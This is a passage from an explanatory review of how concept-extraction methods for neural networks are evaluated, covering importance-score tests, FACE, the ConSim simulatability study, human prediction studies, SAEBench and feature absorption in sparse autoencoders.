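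The method returned 70 concepts for the animals, but its penalty on similarity did not prevent near-duplicates, and the researchers removed 17. Some of the remaining concepts applied to several classes, such as a grass texture that mattered for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats. However, the published examples include only concepts that were close enough to their nearest patches to pass a threshold, so they don't show how many important concepts would look meaningless to a person.

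### The weight of the regularizer

The regularizer could in principle make concepts more coherent but less complete. On the synthetic images, completeness and alignment both stayed above 0.93 when the weight of either part varied from 0.05 to 0.3. On the animal photographs, Yeh and colleagues used much larger weights, and completeness stayed above 0.9 for weights from 2 to 20.

There is no sign of a serious trade-off within these ranges. But the synthetic images are an easy test, because the shapes that determine the labels are also easy for people to recognise. The animal images have no alignment score, and no user study measured whether a higher weight made the concepts more coherent. Yeh and colleagues recommend choosing large weights that still keep completeness high, usually above 0.95, which suggests that they expect completeness to fall if the weights grow too large.

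### Testing the importance scores

Another way to check importance scores is to change the input and see how the prediction changes. Yeh and colleagues did this with their film review classifier, whose average prediction on the test reviews was 0.516, with higher values being more positive. They added five phrases typical of one concept to the end of every test review and measured how much the average changed.

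| Concept, with typical words | ConceptSHAP | Average prediction | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: worst, awful | 0.280 | 0.103 | −0.413 |
| 2: not, too | 0.306 | 0.364 | −0.152 |
| 3: like, love | 0.174 | 0.594 | +0.078 |
| 4: excellent, perfect | 0.141 | 0.678 | +0.162 |

If we rank the concepts by ConceptSHAP and by the size of the change in the prediction, Spearman's rho between the two rankings is 0. Yeh and colleagues suggest that concept 2 ranks first on ConceptSHAP because it helps detect mildly negative reviews that concept 1 misses. With only four concepts, though, small differences can change rho a lot. If concept 2 had changed the prediction slightly more than concept 4, rho would have been 0.6.

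Fel and colleagues adapted three more systematic tests from research on pixel importance. All three start from the rebuilt activations and remove a concept by setting its coefficient to zero.

- Deletion removes the concepts one by one, starting with the most important, and records the class score after each step. A good importance score makes the class score fall quickly.
- Insertion starts with all coefficients at zero and restores the most important concepts first. A good importance score makes the class score rise quickly.
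- μFidelity removes random groups of concepts. It is the correlation between the total importance of each group and the resulting drop in the class score.

At the penultimate layer, the best possible result is easy to work out. The class score there is a weighted sum of the activations, y = w · a + b. If the rebuilt activations are the sum of the concepts vᵢ multiplied by their coefficients uᵢ, then

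y = b + Σ uᵢ(w · vᵢ)

Each concept contributes uᵢ(w · vᵢ), regardless of which others are present. Removing a group lowers the score by the sum of its contributions, so the best order for deletion or insertion is from the largest contribution to the smallest. Fel and colleagues proved that four importance methods always achieve the best possible result on all three tests at this layer:

- Gradient-input multiplies the derivative by the coefficient.
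- Integrated gradients averages the derivative on the way from zero to the actual coefficients and multiplies it by the coefficient.
- Occlusion removes one concept and records the drop in the score.
- RISE averages the score over many random reductions of the other concepts.

Here all four return the contribution, apart from a change of scale or an added constant. The derivative alone returns w · vᵢ and leaves out the coefficient. A concept with a derivative of 3 and a coefficient of 1 contributes 3 to the score, while one with a derivative of 1 and a coefficient of 10 contributes 10, but the derivative ranks the first concept higher. TCAV loses even more information, because the derivative at this layer is the same for every image and so every concept's TCAV score is either 0 or 1.

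The proof fails at earlier layers because the effect of removing a concept can depend on which other concepts are present. When both properties are present in the XOR network, the output is 0. Removing either one raises the output to 1, but removing both leaves it at 0. Occlusion gives each concept an importance of −1, which wrongly implies that removing both would raise the output to 2. Integrated gradients gives each concept 0, which is right for removing both but wrong for removing either one alone. In ResNet50, Fel and colleagues found that importance methods generally did better on all three tests towards the end of the network.

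Importance scores can do perfectly on these tests even when the concept set is far from complete, because the tests remove concepts from the rebuilt activations rather than the original ones. The tests therefore don't detect when the set leaves out a property that decides the prediction. At the penultimate layer, occlusion can reach a μFidelity of 1 with a set whose completeness is close to 0.

Li, Kuang and colleagues (2021), in *Instance-wise or Class-wise?*, avoided rebuilt activations by removing concepts from the images themselves. They extracted concepts as ACE does, by clustering image segments, and compared different rankings of them. One ranking used an approximate Shapley value that considers combinations only with adjacent segments and segments of the same concept. These are the accuracies of Inception-V3 on 20 ImageNet classes, in percent:

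| Ranking | Top concept removed | Top five removed | Only top concept shown | Only top five shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV | 61.0 | 17.9 | 11.6 | 48.6 |
| Occlusion | 34.6 | 8.4 | 44.4 | 61.4 |
| Approximate Shapley value | 34.2 | 4.7 | 46.6 | 67.8 |

Lower is better in the two removal columns, and higher is better in the other two. Most of the improvement over TCAV comes from occlusion, and considering combinations adds a little more. Occlusion has a built-in advantage in the removal test, since it calculates importance by removing segments. But it also did much better than TCAV when the network received only the top concepts.

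### Adding a penalty for changed predictions

Concepts that reconstruct activations well may leave out what the network uses for its predictions. Suppose activations vary along two perpendicular directions, with a variance of 9 along the first and 1 along the second, and the classifier uses only the second. Keeping only the first direction gives an explained variance of 0.9 but preserves no information about the prediction, while keeping only the second gives an explained variance of 0.1 and preserves the prediction perfectly.

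Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, tried to solve this problem for NMF by adding a penalty to its objective:

½‖A − UVᵀ‖² + λ · KL(p ‖ q)

Here p is the set of class probabilities the network predicts from the original activations, and q is the set it predicts from the rebuilt ones. The KL divergence is 0 if p and q are identical and grows as they differ more. In one run with an average divergence of 0.30, rebuilding the activations moved about 27% of the probability from some classes to others.

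They compared FACE with two NMF methods, ICE (by Zhang and colleagues) and CRAFT (which works on crops of images). Each method extracted 25 concepts per class. The images came from ImageNet, COCO (everyday scenes) and CelebA (portraits of celebrities, which the networks sorted by hair colour or by whether the person wore a hat). Lower scores are better on both measures.

| Network and images | Squared error: ICE | CRAFT | FACE | KL divergence: ICE | CRAFT | FACE |
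|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, ImageNet | 0.296 | 0.451 | 0.497 | 0.359 | 0.240 | 0.220 |
| ResNet-34, COCO | 0.308 | 0.457 | 0.462 | 0.596 | 0.600 | 0.458 |
| ResNet-34, CelebA | 0.148 | 0.498 | 0.375 | 0.212 | 0.110 | 0.021 |
| MobileNetV2, ImageNet | 0.117 | 0.191 | 0.180 | 0.469 | 0.400 | 0.221 |
| MobileNetV2, COCO | 0.111 | 0.192 | 0.166 | 0.631 | 0.793 | 0.296 |
| MobileNetV2, CelebA | 0.135 | 0.247 | 0.156 | 0.121 | 0.160 | 0.022 |

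FACE preserved the predictions best in all six cases, and ICE always had the lowest reconstruction error. But FACE also had a lower reconstruction error than CRAFT in four cases. A penalty alone can't explain why FACE did better than CRAFT on both measures, because it keeps the predictions stable by allowing more reconstruction error. Differences in how the methods prepare the data or search for a solution must also contribute.

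Other results from the same paper make it harder to tell how much the penalty contributes. On ImageNet with ResNet-34, the divergence was 0.302 for every tested λ from 10⁻²⁵ (effectively no penalty) to 10⁻⁵. It rose to 0.420 at 0.1 and 1.744 at 100,000, perhaps because strong penalties made the optimisation harder. The starting values had a much larger effect. For one class, replacing random starting values with ones calculated from the activations reduced the divergence from 1.49 to 0.09. However, replacing the KL penalty with one on the squared difference in class scores raised the divergence from 0.220 to 0.315, so the choice of penalty seemed to matter in that experiment.

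Bhusal and colleagues also ran deletion and insertion tests, using accuracy in place of the class score. They define their deletion score so that higher is better. On ImageNet with ResNet-34, FACE scored 0.891 on deletion, against 0.752 for CRAFT and 0.484 for ICE. The insertion scores differed less, at 0.969 for FACE, 0.932 for CRAFT and 0.908 for ICE.

FACE's importance scores were also the most unequal, which the researchers count as an advantage because explanations with few important concepts are simpler. They measured this inequality with the Gini index, which can't exceed 0.96 for 25 concepts. FACE's value of 0.947 on COCO with ResNet-34 implies that the top concept held, on average, more than four fifths of the total importance. The resulting explanation is short but shows little about how the network combines concepts.

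Bhusal and colleagues did not run a user study, so it is unknown whether FACE's concepts are less coherent. Their examples suggest that the concepts can differ from what people expect. For portraits in the grey hair class, CRAFT's top concept highlighted hair, whereas FACE's highlighted facial features. The researchers conclude that the network relies on the face, but a person shown those image patches might not connect them with grey hair.

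## Eleven metrics against the ability to predict a text classifier

A computer can calculate reconstruction, completeness and importance without anyone having to understand the concepts. Simulatability tests understanding by measuring how well someone who has seen an explanation of a network can predict the network's outputs on new inputs. *ConSim* applies this test to concepts extracted from text classifiers and compares the results with eleven standard metrics. Testing thousands of combinations on people would cost too much, so a language model, called the simulator, makes the predictions instead.

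### Teaching a simulator to imitate a classifier

The classifiers sorted short biographies by profession, film reviews by sentiment and tweets by emotion. The researchers extracted concepts for all classes at once from the activations just before the output, then ran the simulator in three phases.

In the initial phase, the simulator receives a description of the task and, in some versions, the most important concepts for each class. Each concept is shown as the five words that activate it most strongly, plus the five that activate it least if it can take negative values. For one biography classifier, NMF found a concept with the words "dentistry", "dentist", "dental", "tooth" and "teeth", which supported the class "dentist". Another concept, with the words "patel", "bangalore", "delhi", "nagar" and "india", also supported "dentist", a link few people would guess from the task alone.

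In the learning phase, the simulator may see 20 texts with the classifier's predictions, sometimes with the concepts that contributed to each prediction. In the evaluation phase, it predicts the classifier's output for 20 new texts. It gets no explanations for these texts, because an explanation could reveal the answer. Simulatability is the share of outputs it predicts correctly.

Half of the texts are ones the classifier gets wrong, so a simulator that labels every text correctly would score about 50%. As a further safeguard, half of the prompt types replace the class names with placeholders, such as "Class_0" for "Surgeon", and the simulator has to infer what each placeholder means from the examples or the concepts.

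### The ranking by pairwise wins

The main simulator was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, which the researchers ran in 24,560 settings for about $7. They treated each setting as a vote instead of averaging the accuracies, because guessing is right half the time with two classes but only a tenth of the time with ten. A method gets two points for beating a rival in the same setting, one for a tie and none for a loss. Its win rate against that rival is its points as a percentage of the maximum, and its rank depends on how many rivals it beats or ties with overall.

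The comparison included two methods closely related to PCA. Singular value decomposition (SVD) is PCA without first subtracting the average activation. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for directions whose coefficients are statistically independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated. The comparison also included two baselines, one that used the raw neurons as concepts and one that gave no explanation.

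| Method | Rank | Win rate against no explanation | Average difference in accuracy from no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| NMF | 1 | 65% | +7.6 points |
| SAE | 2 (tied) | 57% | +3.9 |
| ICA | 2 (tied) | 57% | +3.5 |
| Raw neurons | 4 | 53% | +2.1 |
| No explanation | 5 | | |
| PCA | 6 | 47% | −1.8 |
| SVD | 7 | 44% | −2.8 |

On average, the simulator did slightly worse with concepts from PCA or SVD than with no concepts. Yet *ConSim* notes that SVD scores higher than other methods on several standard metrics. With equal numbers of concepts, SVD is bound to beat NMF on reconstruction error, for the same reason that PCA does.

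The differences varied a lot between settings, with standard deviations of 12 to 15 points. The lowest rankings were also less reliable than the overall ranking suggests, since PCA and SVD both ranked above no explanation on the biographies. The researchers repeated part of the experiment on biographies and tweets with two Google models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro, as additional simulators. With all three simulators, NMF came first and PCA ranked above no explanation, although the paper's text places PCA below it.

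### Correlations with the eleven metrics

The researchers then calculated the rank correlation between simulatability and each metric. They divided the metrics into two groups, complexity and faithfulness.

| Metric | Group | Spearman's rho with simulatability |
|---|---|---|
| Share of concepts active on a text | complexity | −0.620 |
| Number of concepts active on a text (L0) | complexity | −0.382 |
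| Number of concepts | complexity | −0.077 |
| Average cosine similarity of the directions | complexity | 0.073 |
| Share of concepts that are important | complexity | 0.106 |
| Number of important concepts | complexity | 0.204 |
| Average covariance of the coefficients | complexity | 0.215 |
| Completeness | faithfulness | 0.281 |
| Squared error in the activations | faithfulness | 0.394 |
| Squared error in the class scores | faithfulness | 0.420 |
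| KL divergence of the predictions | faithfulness | 0.459 |

A concept counts as important if it accounts for more than 5% of the total importance for at least one class. The last three metrics are errors, so lower values are better. The paper interprets their positive correlations to mean that more faithful concepts are more useful, which implies that the researchers reversed these scores before calculating the correlations.

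*ConSim* reports that simulatability correlates positively with faithfulness and negatively with complexity. It also reports that some metrics in the two groups correlate negatively with each other, and suggests that simulatability measures a trade-off between the groups. The values fit the claim about faithfulness, though the correlations are moderate. Only three of the seven complexity metrics fit the claim about complexity, and one of those correlations is close to zero. Even the strongest correlation, −0.62, accounts for only about 38% of the variation in ranks (0.62² ≈ 0.38).

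Six of the eleven metrics are the same or nearly the same for ICA and PCA, but ICA won 61% of its comparisons with PCA and was 5.2 points more accurate on average. The researchers used FastICA, a standard algorithm that keeps the k leading PCA directions and then rotates and rescales the coefficients. This step can be undone, like the rotation of stripes and wheels described earlier, so with the same k, ICA and PCA rebuild exactly the same activations and lead to the same class scores and predictions. Nearly all their coefficients are nonzero, so L0 and the share of active concepts are also about the same.

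The researchers chose the number of concepts separately for each method, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled. Still, reconstruction is unlikely to explain ICA's lead. More plausibly, ICA leads because it favors coefficients that are close to zero on most texts and large on a few, which would make a concept's top words easier to connect. L0 wouldn't reflect this because it counts a tiny coefficient the same as a large one.

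### Visible and hidden class names

Explanations clearly helped only when the class names were hidden. With visible names, the simulator was most accurate with examples but no explanations, although adding concepts from NMF, SAEs or ICA lowered accuracy by less than a point. With hidden names, those concepts raised accuracy by 5.8 points if the simulator also had examples and by 15.0 points if it didn't. Adding the concepts behind individual predictions did not help further.

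Poché, who had also led the original study, investigated why with Jourdan and other colleagues in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026). They used four other simulators, including Qwen-3.5-9B, and added new datasets. The broad ranking held: SAEs, ICA and a variant of NMF did better than no explanation, and PCA and SVD were near the bottom.

When the names were visible, however, simulators often scored above 70% on several datasets without seeing any examples or explanations. To reach 70% when half of the classifier's predictions are wrong, a simulator must reproduce at least 40% of the errors. Presumably some texts mislead the simulator and the classifier in the same way. On IMDB film reviews, the simulators' answers matched the classifier's only 45 to 53% of the time, but without examples they matched the correct labels more than 90% of the time. The simulators were judging the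 reviews for themselves instead of imitating the classifier, and telling one of them to imitate it generally lowered its scores.

This also helps explain why very different concepts can get the same score. In a task with dentists, physicians and surgeons, the main SVD concept for dentists consisted of academic words such as "Scholarship" and "Professor", which counted against the class, while the SAE's concept included "Dentistry" and "teeth". Both methods had an average simulatability of 0.712. Explanations helped most on an emotion dataset whose classes are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance.

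Hiding the class names also rewards explanations that merely reveal them. Poché and colleagues tested a baseline whose concepts were just the class names. Linking Class_0 to the concept "surgeon" identifies the class for the simulator without explaining how the classifier recognises surgeons. With hidden names, this baseline beat every real extraction method, scoring 2.2 points more than the SAE and 13.8 more than no explanation. With visible names, its lead over no explanation was only 0.2 points, which could be due to chance.

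Some of NMF's lead in the original ranking may therefore come from concepts that resemble class names. The dental concept above would reveal the meaning of a hidden "dentist" class almost as well as the word itself. The concept of Indian names and places is more informative about the classifier, but it may be less useful for decoding the labels. Poché and colleagues used simulators with at most 15 billion parameters and no step-by-step reasoning, so more capable models might make better use of the explanations.

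### Raw neurons and the wording of concepts

Raw neurons did surprisingly well for a baseline that involves no concept extraction. NMF beat them in only 53% of settings, by an average of 1.0 point. One reason may be that the researchers modified two of the classifiers to set negative activations to zero, as NMF requires, and retrained them. The retraining may have made the neurons easier to interpret, leaving less for NMF to improve. Raw neurons ranked first on one of these classifiers and second on the other, but only third or fourth on the three unmodified ones.

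The ranking also depended on how the researchers described the concepts. As an alternative to lists of top words, they asked OpenAI's o1 model to propose labels with example sentences, then gave each concept the label whose sentences activated it most. With these labels, NMF, SAEs and raw neurons tied for first, while ICA dropped from second to fourth. Top words worked better overall, and on IMDB the o1 labels did worse than no explanation. Poché and colleagues later had a language model write descriptions of the concepts, which scored lower than top words in five of six prompt types. A low simulatability score can therefore result from a poor description of a good concept.

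The SAE in *ConSim* followed Anthropic's 2023 recipe, with a penalty on the size of the coefficients. The paper left out newer designs and says it probably underestimated SAEs. In the 2026 replication, a plain SAE came first, ahead of a version of NMF that allows negative numbers in the activations and directions but not in the coefficients. The order among NMF, SAEs and ICA is therefore less certain than their lead over PCA and SVD.

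### Predictions by people

*ConSim* acknowledges that there is no proof that human simulators would produce the same ranking. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) treats the link between simulatability and people's ratings of usefulness as established, and trains a model to stand in for people. But it studies explanations based on parts of the input, which people can read directly, whereas extracted concepts must first be put into words. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses both people and language models as simulators, a design that could test *ConSim*'s ranking, but it covers explanations that models write about themselves.

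The human study of image classifiers described earlier offers some indirect support. People recognised NMF's concepts in new images much more often than PCA's, but the study did not test whether they could predict the classifier's output.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*, asked 24 people to predict a text classifier's output. The texts were 20 beer reviews, to be classified as positive or not, and 20 news articles on four subjects. Participants first classified the texts without help, then saw an explanation from one of four methods and predicted what the classifier would say. The first method, COCKATIEL, uses NMF. The second, ConceptSHAP, refers here to the method of Yeh and colleagues that trains concepts for completeness. The other two, ProtoTEx and Sun and colleagues' own ECO-Concept, both build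 the concepts into the classifier.

| Explanation | Accuracy, beer | Accuracy, news | Confidence (beer, news) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.8% | 70.8% | 4.52, 4.44 |
| COCKATIEL | 96.7% | 83.3% | 4.13, 4.50 |
| ConceptSHAP | 83.3% | 78.3% | 4.22, 3.80 |
| ProtoTEx | 95.0% | 78.3% | 4.28, 4.23 |
| ECO-Concept | 98.3% | 86.7% | 4.45, 4.55 |

All four methods improved participants' accuracy, whereas the effects on language models were small when class names were visible. But unlike *ConSim*'s simulators, participants saw an explanation of the prediction they had to guess, including how much each concept contributed to each class, so they could sometimes read off the answer. The classifiers were also right on 80 to 90% of the chosen texts, so classifying the texts themselves was a good strategy for participants. The study therefore shows that people can use these explanations, but not that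 they learned to predict the classifier on texts without explanations.

Three people answered each question, so each accuracy figure for people given an explanation is based on about 60 answers. ECO-Concept's lead over COCKATIEL is one answer on beer and two on news. Comparing ConceptSHAP with COCKATIEL is more informative, because both explained the same type of classifier, RoBERTa. ConceptSHAP, which trains for completeness, helped people less than COCKATIEL, which uses NMF, by about eight answers on beer and three on news. This fits *ConSim*'s finding that, of the four faithfulness metrics, completeness had the weakest correlation with simulatability. Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues likewise note in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* that one method for image classifiers improves completeness but can produce explanations that are hard to understand.

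Coherence, however, closely tracked how well people could predict the classifier. Sun and colleagues also ran an intruder test with four texts per question. On both datasets, the methods ranked in the order ECO-Concept, COCKATIEL, ProtoTEx, ConceptSHAP. The ranking for predicting the classifier was the same on the beer dataset, and the only difference on the news dataset was that ProtoTEx and ConceptSHAP tied.

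As in the image study, confidence was a poor indicator of how much an explanation helped. COCKATIEL's explanations raised accuracy on beer by 16 points but lowered average confidence from 4.52 to 4.13.

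## Two hundred sparse autoencoders on eight measures

The studies above each compared a handful of extraction methods. SAEBench (Karvonen et al.) compared over 200 versions of a single method, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), on eight measures. The SAEs that reconstructed activations best were generally not the best at isolating concepts.

The SAEs decompose activations from a middle layer of one of two language models, Google's Gemma-2-2B or the much smaller Pythia-160M. They have about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents, and their L0 ranges from 20 to 1,000. All were trained on the same 500 million tokens in the same order, so differences in scores should come from the SAE's size, sparsity or design.

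The seven designs differ mainly in how they keep most latents inactive. ReLU SAEs use the penalty described earlier, on the sum of the coefficients. P-annealing SAEs gradually change that penalty during training so that it comes closer to a count of active latents. TopK SAEs keep the k largest coefficients for each token, while BatchTopK SAEs keep the largest across a whole batch of tokens, so the number of active latents can vary between tokens. JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each latent, and Gated SAEs compute whether a latent is active separately from how active it is. Matryoshka SAEs select latents as BatchTopK does but have a different training objective, explained below.

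### What the measures test

Written as a formula, the loss recovered score described earlier is

loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H − H₀)

H is the model's normal loss, H* is its loss with the rebuilt activations, and H₀ is its loss with the layer set to zero. If these were 2.0, 2.3 and 12.0, the score would be 9.7/10 = 0.97.

SAEBench computes its automated interpretability score with the yes-or-no test described earlier. GPT-4o-mini judges 14 passages for each of 1,000 latents per SAE. Two are the passages that activate the latent most, two come from a sample weighted towards strong activation, and ten are random. Since a typical latent is inactive on most random passages, a judge that always answered "inactive" would be right about 71% of the time.

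K-sparse probing tests whether a few latents are enough to detect a concept that people have labelled. To test for the concept "dentist", for example, one runs biographies of dentists and other people through the SAE and averages each latent's activation over each text. One then picks the k latents whose averages differ most between the two groups and trains a simple classifier on them. The score is the classifier's accuracy on new biographies. SAEBench has 35 such yes-or-no tasks, covering professions, product reviews, languages, programming languages and news topics. Karvonen and colleagues focus on k = 1, because a concept is easiest to work with if it has its own latent.

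The next test comes from *RAVEL* (2024), which measures how well interpretability methods can separate different facts about the same thing. Suppose we want to make the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer that Parisians speak French. A training procedure chooses a set of the SAE's latents, and the researchers copy the values of those latents from the token "Tokyo" to the token "Paris". The cause score is the share of cases in which the targeted fact changes as intended, and the isolation score is the share in which the other facts stay the same. RAVEL averages the two, and a supervised method that learned its own directions for these facts reached an average of 0.87.

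Two further tests delete latents instead of copying them. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, developed both from an existing procedure in which a person removes unwanted latents from a classifier. In spurious correlation removal (SCR), the researchers train a classifier to tell professors from nurses, but all the professors in the training set are men and all the nurses are women. The classifier therefore learns to rely partly on gender. The researchers then set the latents most related to gender to zero and test the classifier on a balanced set of biographies:

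SCR = (accuracy after deletion − accuracy before) / (accuracy of an unbiased classifier − accuracy before)

If deletion raised accuracy from 0.70 to 0.80 and an unbiased classifier reached 0.95, the score would be 0.10/0.25 = 0.4. To choose which latents to delete, the researchers train a second classifier to detect gender. They rank the latents by how far each one's direction points along that classifier's, multiplied by the difference in the latent's average activation between men and women. The main results use the top 20.

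Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) doesn't need a biased training set. The researchers train one classifier for each of several professions, such as dentist, architect and attorney. They then delete the latents most related to dentists and compare how much accuracy the dentist classifier loses with how much the others lose. If the dentist classifier lost 30 points and the others lost 4 on average, the score for dentists would be 0.26. The published formula subtracts the original accuracy from the accuracy after deletion, which would give good SAEs negative scores. The reported scores are positive, so the researchers presumably used the size of the drop.

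*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) later found SCR and TPP too unreliable for comparing SAEs, so results on these two measures deserve less weight than the rest. The remaining measures are feature absorption and an unlearning score, which tests the removal of dangerous biology knowledge.

### Feature splitting and absorption

A concept with one latent in a small SAE often has several in a larger one, which is called feature splitting. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an SAE with one latent for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". This kind of splitting does little harm because the two latents are easy to find and together still cover the concept.

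The same researchers identified a more troublesome kind of splitting called feature absorption. In an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, one latent seemed to detect words starting with S but stayed inactive on "short". A latent for variants of "short" was active instead. Its direction pointed about a fifth as much towards "starts with S" as the main latent's did, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed about as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main latent would have.

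Deleting the "short" latent greatly reduced the model's ability to name the word's first letter. Deleting it had no significant effect once the researchers had removed the "starts with S" part of its direction. The model was therefore using first-letter information from a latent that a person would have labelled "short". Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds published by other researchers.

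SAEBench measures absorption on first letters. For each letter, a classifier trained on the original activations provides a direction, and sparse probing finds the main latent for the letter. If adding another latent to the probe raises its F1 score (a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms) by more than 0.03, that latent also counts as a main one, so ordinary splitting isn't mistaken for absorption. On words where the main latents fall short, the absorption score is

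contribution of other latents / (contribution of other latents + contribution of main latents)

where each contribution is measured along the letter's direction. If the main latent contributed 3 and others contributed 1, the score would be 0.25. If the main latent was silent, it would be 1. Words without a shortfall count as 0, and the final score is the average over all words that the classifier gets right.

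The original test by Chanin and colleagues counted only cases in which the main latents did not activate at all and one other latent dominated. It also required deletion experiments, which stop working in later layers because the model has already moved the letter information to another token. The SAEBench version works at every layer and includes partial absorption, but its published settings count any other latent that points even slightly along the letter's direction, so some of the measured absorption may come from chance overlaps.

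### How absorption lowers L0

Absorption is a consequence of rewarding sparsity. Suppose a model represents "mammal" by a direction m and "pig" by a perpendicular direction p, both of length 1. A token about a dog has the activations m, and a token about a pig has the activations m + p, because every pig is a mammal. Out of 100 tokens, 20 are about other mammals, 5 are about pigs, and 75 are about neither. Two dictionaries can rebuild all of them:

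| | Separate concepts | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Directions in the dictionary | m and p | m and m + p |
| Active on a dog | "mammal" | "mammal except pig" |
| Active on a pig | "mammal" and "pig" | "pig" |
| Active latents over 100 tokens | 20 × 1 + 5 × 2 = 30 | 20 × 1 + 5 × 1 = 25 |
| L0 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |

The encoder can easily produce the second pattern by computing the first latent as (m − p) · a and setting negative results to zero. This gives 1 for a dog and 1 − 1 = 0 for a pig.

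Chanin and colleagues proved that the penalty on the sum of the coefficients favors absorption too. If a fraction q of tokens are about pigs and a fraction r about other mammals, absorption lowers the penalty from 2q + r to q + r. Every intermediate degree of absorption also lowers it, so training can move towards full absorption in small steps without increasing the reconstruction error. Many SAEs require all directions to have length 1, in which case a pig's single coefficient would be √2, or about 1.41, which is still less than the sum of two coefficients of 1. In a simulation with the same frequencies as in this example (25% for the general concept and 5% for the specific one), the SAE learned a latent for the general concept that was inactive whenever the specific one was present.

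The scores disagree because the first latent's failure to fire on pigs affects them differently. Reconstruction error is unchanged and L0 improves. A description such as "mammals" would still predict the latent's activation on most passages, since few mention pigs, so the automated interpretability score would barely fall. But a 1-sparse probe for mammals that relied on this latent would find only 20 of the 25 mammals, missing all 5 pigs. Deleting the latent to remove the concept "mammal" would leave the concept in place for every pig.

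An SAE can also use fewer active latents by merging concepts that occur together. If red triangles are common, a single "red triangle" latent replaces the separate "red" and "triangle" latents for each one. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) discusses both problems and notes that larger dictionaries offer more opportunities for them.

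### Matryoshka SAEs

Bussmann and colleagues designed the Matryoshka SAE to discourage absorption. Like a set of nesting dolls, it contains several dictionaries of increasing size. Each one must reconstruct the activations without help from the latents outside it. The training objective adds up their errors:

Σₘ ‖a − âₘ‖²

where âₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents. In the main experiment on Gemma-2-2B, m took the values 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536.

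Suppose the "mammal" latent in the earlier example belongs to the smallest dictionary, and the "pig" latent appears only in the largest. If "mammal" is active on pigs, the smallest dictionary rebuilds a pig as m, with a squared error of ‖p‖² = 1. If the "pig" latent has absorbed "mammal", the smallest dictionary rebuilds a pig as zero, with a squared error of ‖m + p‖² = 2. Absorption still reduces the number of active latents, but it now raises the smallest dictionary's total error over 100 tokens from 5 to 10.

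An ordinary BatchTopK SAE with a fixed L0 can spend the latents it saves through absorption on describing something else. This helps explain why it reconstructs activations better than a Matryoshka SAE with the same L0. Bussmann and colleagues compared the two designs at 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 72% | 70% |
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
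| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |

The Matryoshka SAE had about 90% less absorption than BatchTopK, though its explained variance was 2 points lower. At larger values of L0, it preserved the language model's predictions about as well as BatchTopK did, even though it reconstructed the activations less accurately. The two designs also had similar automated interpretability scores, despite the large difference in absorption.

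Comparing variations of the Matryoshka design gives better evidence of a trade-off than comparing unrelated designs. When Bussmann and colleagues put more weight on the largest dictionary's error, the SAE preserved predictions better but did worse on absorption and SCR. Using three nested dictionaries instead of five had the same effect. Using ten reduced absorption slightly more than using five, but clearly lowered the loss-recovered and automated interpretability scores. A researcher who tuned these settings for reconstruction would therefore choose ones that protect general concepts less well.

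### The reversal in SAEBench

At an L0 below 100, BatchTopK SAEs had the best reconstruction for a given sparsity in SAEBench, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, p-annealing and ReLU. Yet Matryoshka SAEs, only fifth in this ranking, came first on five of the eight measures at the values of L0 that researchers typically use. These results are for SAEs with about 65,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B:

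| Measure | Best design at usual L0 | L0 that tends to score best |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | BatchTopK | high |
| Automated interpretability | no clear leader | low |
| Absorption | Matryoshka | high |
| 1-sparse probing | Matryoshka | moderate |
| RAVEL | Matryoshka | above 400 |
| SCR | Matryoshka | 20 to 200 |
| TPP | Matryoshka | above 400 |

The Matryoshka SAEs' lead on probing is the least certain of their five. Karvonen and colleagues list them as the best in the paper but only "near best" in their online summary, and probing scores fell within a narrow range for all designs. If we set aside probing, SCR and TPP, the reversal still appears on absorption and RAVEL. RAVEL, which tests changes to the model's answers, is the more independent check of the two because Matryoshka SAEs were built to solve absorption.

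Nobody knows the true concepts in Gemma-2-2B, so the labelled concepts in SAEBench could happen to suit Matryoshka SAEs. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) avoided this problem by using artificial activations built from 16,384 known directions. It matched each latent to a true direction and measured how closely the two agreed. Matryoshka SAEs again had poor explained variance, but they recovered the true directions best and most accurately detected when those directions were active.

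Matching Pursuit SAEs, which pick latents one at a time to reduce the remaining error, instead reconstructed the artificial activations well without learning the true directions. They reduced their error by using slight overlaps between those directions. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations well with the wrong concepts, even when the right ones exist and are known. About two thirds of the artificial directions belong to hierarchies like that of mammals and pigs, which gives Matryoshka SAEs an advantage. This advantage might be smaller on real activations, where nobody knows how common such hierarchies are.

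### ReLU SAEs and probing

The rankings of other designs also varied by measure. Gated SAEs recovered more loss than p-annealing SAEs but consistently had more absorption. ReLU SAEs were weak on most measures and recovered the least loss, yet the largest ones, at an L0 above 200, had the highest 1-sparse probing scores in the comparison.

Karvonen and colleagues don't explain this result. Absorption tends to fall as L0 rises, which could help a single latent cover a whole concept, but that would benefit the other designs too. Researchers who compare SAEs only at an L0 of 20 to 200 would miss the ReLU SAEs' lead.

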